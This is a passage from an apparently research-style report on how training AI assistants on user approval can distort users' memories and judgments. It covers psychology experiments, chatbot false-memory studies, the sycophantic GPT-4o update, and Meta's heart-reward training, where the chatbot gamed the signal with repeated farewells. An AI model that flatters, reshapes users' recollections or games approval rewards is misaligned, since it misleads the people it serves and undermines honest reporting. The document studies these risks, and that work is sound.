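| Echoes the user | "You rely on me too much" | "Your use looks fine" | "You rely on me too much" |
| Soothes the user | "Your use looks fine" | "Your use looks fine" | "Your use looks fine" |

Researchers can't tell an honest assistant from a soothing one using only the first column, or from one that echoes the user using only the last. They could also ask the assistant about the same pattern of reliance on a competitor's assistant. If it judged reliance on its own company's product more leniently, that would show a bias unrelated to the user's feelings.

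That would measure what assistants say but not whether it changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers could randomly give consenting users who ask about their reliance on the assistant an answer based on their record, a soothing answer or no answer. Some weeks later, they would ask whether the users were glad they had relied on the assistant. An independent evaluator who had not seen the answers would judge how far each user had met the goals they set at the start. If the soothing answer raised reported endorsement without helping users meet their goals, that would be good evidence of manipulated endorsement. The group that got no answer would show how much people come to approve of their past choices on their own.

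## Psychological experiments on shifting people's judgments of past choices

People often grow fonder of their own decisions even when nobody influences them, and an assistant's influence would add to that. To answer the April question, the project manager has to remember March, compare it with how the month would have gone without the assistant, and decide whether the result was good enough. Psychologists have shifted people's answers at each of these steps. The evidence is strongest for memory and weakest for politeness and gratitude. Most of it concerns subjects such as faces, vacations and crime videos, and most of the ratings were collected within a single session, so it shows how a judgment can shift but not how far an assistant could shift reported endorsement.

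### False memories from a conversation

People partly reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, and they can fill the gaps with details they picked up later. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot could supply such details. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group then filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false, such as that the robbers had come by car. A second group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and a third from a language-model chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with each answer and reinforce it. A control group took the memory test without answering these questions first.

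| Group | False details remembered, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who had talked to the language-model chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and they were still more confident a week later. The gap in false memories shrank over the week from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4 because the control group made more mistakes.

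The underlying effect has been replicated many times. In one experiment, researchers persuaded a quarter of participants that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and in a larger replication the figure was 35%. Chan and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of eight studies in which researchers suggested invented events to 423 people, about 30% of whom formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal details and participants were asked to imagine the event but not shown a photo of it. An assistant with a memory feature has many such details to use.

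Evidence from chatbots is thinner. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 180 people who read an article, those who discussed it with a misleading chatbot formed more false memories than those who read a misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that this study tested only immediate recall of material that meant little to the participants. The two chatbot experiments also share several researchers, who set up the chatbots to mislead people or reinforce their mistakes. The results therefore show that a chatbot can produce false memories, not that ordinary assistants do. However, training on approval already tends to make assistants behave much as if they had been instructed to agree with the user and praise her answers.

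### How choosing changes liking and memory

*Choice-supportive memory* is the tendency to remember a chosen option as better than it was, or a rejected one as worse. Someone who buys a house may later remember it as having the lovely view that belonged to the house she turned down. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini et al., 2017) reviewed the research and found solid evidence that people make this kind of mistake when asked which option a feature belonged to. The evidence that people invent new features, distort facts or selectively forget them is much weaker.

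People's memories can also favor an option that someone else picked for them. In one experiment in the review, 172 adults either chose between options such as restaurants and movie theaters or had an option assigned to them. Half an hour later, the memories of those assigned an option favored it if they believed the researchers had assigned it in their best interest. Otherwise, their memories slightly favored the other option. The project manager who lets a trusted assistant choose for her might therefore remember its choice too favorably, although the experiments in the review did not use an AI to make the choice.

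In another experiment in the review, people remembered the option they *believed* they had chosen more favorably, even when they had chosen a different one. So if a conversation gave the project manager a false memory of her decision, her memory of each option's merits could shift to match.

Choosing also changes how much people like things. In the usual experiment, people rate several options, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen option higher the second time. Critics objected that the choice might only reveal a preference that the first rating had measured badly. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 people, that had controlled for this. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign that publication bias explained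 it.

*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* had people choose blindly between vacation destinations, so that existing preferences couldn't guide them, and their ratings still changed. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which the change was still there three years later, but only if people had made the choice themselves rather than on a computer's instructions. An endorsement survey would probably take place much sooner than three years after the choice.

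Leaving the final decision to the user is usually good practice. If it also makes her fonder of the outcome, an assistant that does so could score better in April than one that decides for her, even if the advice was identical. (Growing fonder of a job one has already accepted can be a benefit in itself, which makes the extra approval hard to classify.)

### What would have happened without the assistant

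The project manager can only guess how March would have gone without the assistant. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such guesses are in three studies with 2,691 people. Some people predicted how long simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist, would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks.

| | Predicted | Actual |
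|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |

The actual time saving was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier half of the tasks the chatbot made people ten seconds slower. People made a different mistake about mental effort, accurately predicting how much the chatbot would require but overestimating the effort of working alone.

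Using the chatbot strengthened people's mistaken belief that it saved time. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do them alone. Those who had used the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were more inclined to think it saved time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a preregistered study of 1,237 people, found the same illusion about AI but not about imagined help from another person.

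This is good evidence that people overestimate how much time AI saves them on small tasks. It is weaker evidence about a month of drafting reports, where the savings may be real and large. The main estimates were also predictions, and the researchers did not test whether the chatbot's remarks could change them. An assistant that regularly estimated the time it had saved could reinforce users' existing tendency to overestimate it.

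People also revise their view of their earlier condition. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found that patients who had a hernia repaired or their gallbladder removed reported more improvement when they looked back than their ratings before and after surgery showed. Asking people "how much better are things now?" may therefore show more improvement than comparing their answers to two questionnaires a month apart.

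The revision can also go the other way. In *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning*, 335 people rated their skills before a course, then rated those earlier skills again after it. The two ratings differed significantly in 23 of 35 areas, and in 22 of those the later rating was higher, which makes the course look less useful. Neither study involved AI, but together they suggest that people's idea of their own starting point is not fixed, and that an assistant's reminders of how hard things used to be could change it.

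### The wording and timing of the request

A questionnaire can alter the memory it is supposed to measure. In the robbery experiment, five misleading questions in an ordinary survey doubled the number of false memories. A scripted chatbot that asked the same questions did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so the wording rather than the chatbot probably caused most of this effect. Chan and colleagues also cite a classic study by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, in which witnesses to a filmed car accident gave markedly different estimates of its speed depending on whether the question used a verb such as "contacted" or "hit".

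The question "How much time did the assistant save you?" presupposes that it saved some. Even a question without a false assumption can bias the answer, because people tend to agree with whatever is suggested to them. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues warn that this *acquiescence bias* could lead people to say yes if researchers ask whether an AI system changed their behavior. "Are you glad you relied on it?" also invites a yes, which favors the company.

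Timing can matter more than wording. In Liang and colleagues' study, for instance, shoppers gave the chatbot trained on immediate feedback lower ratings once they knew whether the product met their needs. A company that surveys users just after they finish a successful task will get a better score than one that picks a random day. If the assistant can influence when the survey appears, training could reward it for choosing moments when users are likely to rate it highly. Nobody appears to have tested this with reported endorsement.

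### Self-justification

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that a choice has been switched. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people chose which of two faces they found more attractive and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. 87% of the switches went unnoticed at the time, and some people justified their supposed choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

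*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with 50 people comparing AI answers, as paid raters do when a company trains an assistant. On four trials each, participants saw the answer they had rejected presented on the next page as the one they had picked, and had to explain why they had picked it. They failed to report 91% of the switches. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

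Many of these people may have noticed the switches and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants objected to 56% of the switches at the time but could identify 84% of them afterward, and their pupils widened even when they didn't object. Nine of the ten who never objected said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment.

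People who don't object to a false version of their choice may also still remember the real one. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered 88 people's ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of the changes, but when the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating only 3% of the time. But other experiments that Wu cites found that switched choices carried over into later preferences and even voting intentions. So if an assistant misstates what the project manager decided and she doesn't object, she may or may not believe the false version in April.

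*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. In theory, people relieve it by changing one of those thoughts. In the standard test, students write an essay in favor of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will come to like the policy more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

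Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories and recruited 4,898 people. Students in the free-choice group did feel freer to refuse, but their attitudes after the essay were no more favorable than those of students who were simply told to write it (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations). Writing the essay did have an effect, since students who argued for the policy under free choice ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favorable to it than students who wrote about a neutral topic.

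The theory's central prediction therefore failed, but people who argue for a position do seem to move toward it. If the project manager spends an evening explaining to the assistant why moving was the right decision, she may persuade herself a little. The students were writing for a university committee, and it is unknown whether an AI audience has the same effect.

*Effort justification* is the related idea that people value things more if they suffered to get them. 1cademy's *Aronson and Mills' Experiment on Justification of Effort* summarizes the 1959 study behind it. Students who went through a difficult initiation before joining a dull discussion group liked the group more than students who had an easy initiation or none. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) reports a replication that changed the design to rule out other explanations. These two early studies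 are weak evidence, given what happened when dozens of laboratories repeated the essay experiment. If the idea applies to assistants, users who spent weeks correcting one would rate it more highly, but the work might just as well leave them frustrated with it.

### Politeness, gratitude and attachment

Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people rated a computer more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. The Dish's *Following Our Programming* (2013) describes a similar experiment on gratitude, in which people spent much more time helping a computer with a color-matching task if it had earlier given them useful search results. An endorsement question inside the assistant's own app seems likely to produce both effects.

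But these effects have replicated poorly. A public replication database lists just one later attempt to replicate the politeness study in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), and that attempt, made with robots in 2020, failed. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) directly repeated an early experiment in this line of research and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology this way only while it is new.

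*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that people will apply social rules to chatbots because chatbots are fairly new and much more engaging than a 1990s desktop computer. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that warmth can build attachment, but it does not show whether warmth raises reported endorsement. An easy test of whether users spare the feelings of an assistant that seems to care about them would be to have the assistant ask half of them for a rating and a plain web page ask the rest.

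### How training could find these effects

An assistant can learn to shift users' judgments this way without anyone at the company knowing the psychology research. As Carroll and colleagues note, language models learn some manipulative habits by imitating human writing. An assistant will therefore sometimes retell events too favorably, or credit itself with saving the user hours, before any training on endorsement begins. If users who see this behavior report endorsement slightly more often, training makes it more common.

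A test on a popular assistant could detect even a small effect. Suppose 70% of users say yes, and one of the assistant's habits shifts their judgments by a tenth of a standard deviation, a quarter of the effect in Enisman and colleagues' meta-analysis. If judgments are normally distributed and users say yes whenever their judgment passes a fixed threshold, about 73.4% will now say yes. Comparing two versions with roughly 2,800 respondents each would detect that difference 80% of the time. A popular assistant could reach that many people in a day, while few psychologists can recruit them for one experiment.

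A single yes from a user covers hundreds of replies. Training on individual replies is therefore more likely to reinforce habits that occur in many conversations and work on most people, such as frequent cheerful summaries, than a subtle retelling that works on one user.

The usual checks on a reward model might not reveal the problem either. Wu trained reward models after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When half were swapped, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers gave no real improvement, but the scores still rose with the number of answers. Influence on users could be harder to spot than random swaps because it pushes answers in a consistent direction that a reward model can learn.

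### What a transcript would show

A log of the conversations would expose some of these effects much more readily than others.

| Effect | Possible trace in the log | What makes it hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| False memories | An account of past events that contradicts earlier messages | Events outside the chat leave no record |
| Misstated choices | A decision attributed to the user that she never made | She may have changed her mind elsewhere |
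| Inflated comparison | Claims about time saved or trouble avoided | Nobody knows what would have happened |
| Self-persuasion | Repeated invitations to explain why a decision was right | Useful reflection can look the same |
| Choice-supportive memory | Only a record of who made the decision | The change happens in the user's head |
| Attachment and gratitude | A warm tone across many sessions | No single message stands out |
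| Wording and timing of the survey | None, unless the request appears in the chat | The evidence is in the survey system |

Contradictions are the easiest to detect, because a second model can compare what the assistant says about March with the messages from March. Asking users whether they noticed any influence is less reliable. They may not have noticed it, they may say yes because the question suggests it, or they may have noticed and not mention it, like some participants in Grassi and colleagues' experiment.

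Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A digest that lists the project manager's six best reports but leaves out the two her boss sent back contains nothing false. An auditor with the full record could see what was left out, but would still have to compare users who received the digest with similar users who didn't to know whether it changed anyone's answer.

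## Case reports: ChatGPT and Meta AI tuned on user approval

Outsiders can rarely audit an assistant this way, because the company running it holds both the conversations and the ratings. Most of what they know about training on real users' approval comes from accounts that OpenAI and Meta chose to publish and from journalists' interviews with staff. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Meta trained Meta AI on heart reactions. Both signals measure immediate approval, and neither company describes asking users weeks later whether they were glad they had relied on the assistant.

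### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated it. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones in a single model, and reviewed that model for release. During training, they scored its answers with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The model's behavior depended on how heavily they weighted each signal.

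For the April update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The review before release gave mixed results. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions, and the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. In such tests, the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Staff also chat with each new model in what they call "vibe checks", and some of these expert testers said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the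 users' approval, and it gave more weight to the users' approval.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on April 24, 2025 and finished on April 25. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had judged the behavior serious enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

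OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

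That last promise moves toward optimizing for reported endorsement. It would help against flattery that users tire of or come to regret, but not against an assistant that, like policy S, keeps reframing the experience. The statement doesn't explain how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

### Version HH

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that by April 2025 the ChatGPT team had adopted the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure. Engineers built many candidates for the update, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. A version called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return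 daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts.

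User approval was therefore both a training reward and a criterion for release, which made the A/B test a poor check on the training. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people would tend to do well in any test that counted thumbs-up. The vibe check was more independent, because OpenAI had not trained the model on those testers' reactions.

Users complained as soon as HH was public. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's most vocal users. The average user may have kept liking it, and if so, collecting more of the same ratings would not have exposed the problem.

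The rollback restored a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone gains in math, science and coding.

The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was public for only a few days, so it can't account for cases spread over months. These cases also can't show how often such crises happen or how much the chatbot contributed to each one.

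### How much the thumbs explain

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its published explanation, where it called its assessment early and said that each of the changes may have played a part. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

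To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with each change left out. Neither account mentions such a comparison. OpenAI also gave no figures for the weight on thumbs, the size of the A/B test or users' margin of preference for the new model. GG was already sycophantic before the April update added its reward, so that reward can't be the whole story. (OpenAI's first statement does suggest that earlier models had learned from thumbs in some way.)

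The experiments with simulated users make it plausible that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings encouraged flattery. The GPT-4o case is a weak test of this, but it is better evidence about release decisions. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it overrode its own testers because users liked the model, and the newspaper's sources agree that it did so. Selection bias is still a problem, because OpenAI published its explanation after a public outcry and would probably not have published one for a slightly flattering version that nobody complained about.

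### From sycophancy scores back to user signals

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in real use, then used that score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

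Those are large improvements, but OpenAI had trained the model against such a score, and the system card does not report whether the results were checked with a different scorer. OpenAI also still used user signals to train ChatGPT's router, which selects the model that answers each request. The router's training data included when users switched models and which responses they preferred.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying customers said they preferred its conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The Decoder reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still chatting with GPT-4o each day and that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions over the decision. Altman described it as a model that some users really loved and that was causing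 others harm they didn't want.

Users' wish to keep GPT-4o is the closest thing in this case to reported endorsement, because it came from people who knew the model well. Its most devoted users would surely have endorsed it in a survey, but that survey could have missed people who had been harmed and had stopped using ChatGPT.

Meanwhile, commercial pressure was pushing OpenAI back toward user approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

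Altman followed with a "code red" memo on December 1. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that the memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users rather than professional evaluations. They write that an earlier shift toward such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic while greatly increasing ChatGPT's daily users. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Altman reportedly believed that the company had mitigated the worst effects and could now get the benefits.

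Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* adds that Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, the voting site for which Meta had tuned its Llama 4 variant. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) says that Altman didn't specify exactly which fixes to prioritize. Using "user signals" could mean anything from rewarding thumbs-up to studying complaints. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI wanted to use more feedback, but they do not establish how the training changed.

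### Complaints as a test set

OpenAI's 2026 documents give few details about the rewards it uses in training. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, lists information that users provide or generate as part of the training data. It doesn't say whether users' ratings served as a reward, and it has no section on sycophancy.

The card does report a related measure, emotional reliance. OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users and counted the replies that complied with its policies. For emotional reliance, 96.1% of replies from the main new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, but OpenAI did not consider the difference significant. For self-harm, compliance fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, yet live tests showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.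 As in April 2025, an internal warning conflicted with reassuring results from live use, but this time the live results measured how often replies were undesirable rather than how much users liked them.

OpenAI also tests new models on past conversations in which users flagged factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a default model introduced in May made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially challenging conversations of this kind. According to the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual errors in such conversations by about another 60%. For that card, a separate model with web access checked for errors.

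This is a safer way to use feedback because an assistant can't improve its score by pleasing anyone. The company uses the complaint only to decide where to look, and judges the new answer by something other than the user's opinion. The method also builds on OpenAI's observation that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which may be the best argument for one-click ratings. But it can find only the errors that users notice, and it needs facts to check answers against.

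### Meta's heart reactions

Meta ran a cleaner experiment, in which the trained versions differed only in how much weight they gave to user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to relying on paid annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers and whose judgments may not reflect what users want from a chatbot. Users of Meta AI can hold down on a reply and add a heart. They do this for only about 0.1% of replies, so this approval signal comes from an unusual set of replies.

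The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, defined as whether someone was still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. These estimates adjust for how much people used the chatbot that day. But enthusiastic people may still be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

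Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly for hearts. The average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The researchers therefore recommend the model as a check before release, provided that a company also tests helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They found the model poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

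They next trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the weights were 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
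| Change in predicted hearts | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

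The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, so a defender of user feedback could argue that its decline only shows that annotators and users want different things. The farewells are harder to defend. Users often leave a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the chatbot overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

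Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight. But more than half of the increase in the use of "bye" occurred at a weight of 0.1, and in one of their examples, that version answers a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and someone deciding whether to move to another city may need those questions more than encouragement.

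The rate of hearts kept rising, unlike the gold scores in the overoptimization experiments. The predicted gains were within the margin of error of the actual ones, so a more accurate model of hearts would not have solved the problem, which was that replies can get hearts without being useful. The researchers found that lowering the weight limited the damage, and they suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. They do not report whether the extra hearts led more people to return.

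### Why a later Meta team limited user signals

Researchers on another Meta project reached a more skeptical conclusion about training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim was to increase engagement. The main reward came from annotators' preferences, but the team also trained models to predict users' thumbs, hearts and written feedback, and whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

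Nie and colleagues judged these models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the models undervalued clarifying questions. Thumbs-up also clustered at the ends of conversations, where pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied with the activity, so a model could predict approval by recognizing an activity such as romantic role-play, without assessing the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

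An endorsement survey would avoid some of these problems, since it is not tied to the last message. An assistant could still score well because people feel grateful for the kind of use they put it to, or because its users were happy to begin with, rather than because it is good.

The team had also seen optimization go wrong in its twelfth version. A reward model based on users' conversations scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep a new version's reward-model win rates below 65% and treated a large gap between the two models as a warning. It still uses predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help choose training examples, which applies less optimization pressure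 than using those predictions as a direct reward.

However, some habits that spread in training don't come from the reward model. When the researchers removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in a conversation.

The twelfth version stood out as a failure because engagement fell. A version like HH, which users liked and returned to more often, would probably have passed the same live test.

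## Conversation logs: what users approve of and what they regret

Live tests, such as Meta's, count ratings and return visits, but learning what users were approving of requires reading the conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, and more than 500,000 earlier ones that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most of these ratings measure immediate approval, but a few came from people who had already acted on the advice and returned to the same conversation to say how it went, which makes those ratings a little like hindsight feedback.

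### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressuring her to put economic needs ahead of the environment when she doesn't rank them that way. Or it could distort her actions by drafting a public comment that misstates her position, which she then sends. Deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill.

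A chat log rarely shows what someone values or did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these distortions. For example, an assistant might call someone a narcissist after hearing only the user's side of a quarrel. The researchers called a distortion *actualized* only if the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as the user regretting a message they had sent.

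A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe". In a check on 50 conversations, its ratings matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential, so the frequencies below are approximate. They come from the December conversations and, for severe potential, from Anthropic's summary of the study. The approval results come from the rated conversations, 79.8% of which received a thumbs-up.

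| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of actual distortion | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Approval, moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Approval, signs of actual distortion | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

Severe potential was rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 each day with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

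Users usually asked for what the assistant gave them, either a judgment on whether they were in the wrong or a message written for them, and they seldom objected to it. High approval in these conversations therefore need not mean that the assistant manipulated anyone, as some people may simply want to hand over a decision.

### How much the ratings show

The ratings don't show that users preferred a distorting reply to a better one, because they never saw a better one. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it is unclear which reply prompted it. Users also choose whether to rate, so the ratings probably overrepresent very good and very bad experiences.

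Timing may also explain part of the difference. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the share of ratings that were positive rose from 73% to 84%, and disempowerment potential became more common over roughly the same period. Conversations with such potential therefore came disproportionately from months when approval was generally higher. This could raise their approval rate by at most about four percentage points above the overall average. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area but don't report checking it month by month.

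The reversal for distorted actions follows partly from how they were defined. Regret was one of the signs of a distorted action, and people who have just said they regret following the assistant's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The definition of distorted beliefs may also partly explain their high approval, since the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers had found no real examples on which to test that classifier and it flagged nothing in the December sample.

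### Does a preference model reward these replies?

If users' approval of these conversations carried over into training, assistants would learn to have more of them. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in a standard preference model, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with the user inviting a disempowering reply, for example by asking to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size.

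Picking from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. That share should have risen if the preference model tended to score disempowering replies higher, as users' thumbs ratings did. This is some reassurance that a developer can train on human preferences without strongly rewarding disempowerment. But the preference model didn't discourage it either, even though better replies were often available. The test also gives little evidence about a reward model trained only on thumbs ratings or endorsement survey answers, and choosing among 32 replies is fairly weak selection.

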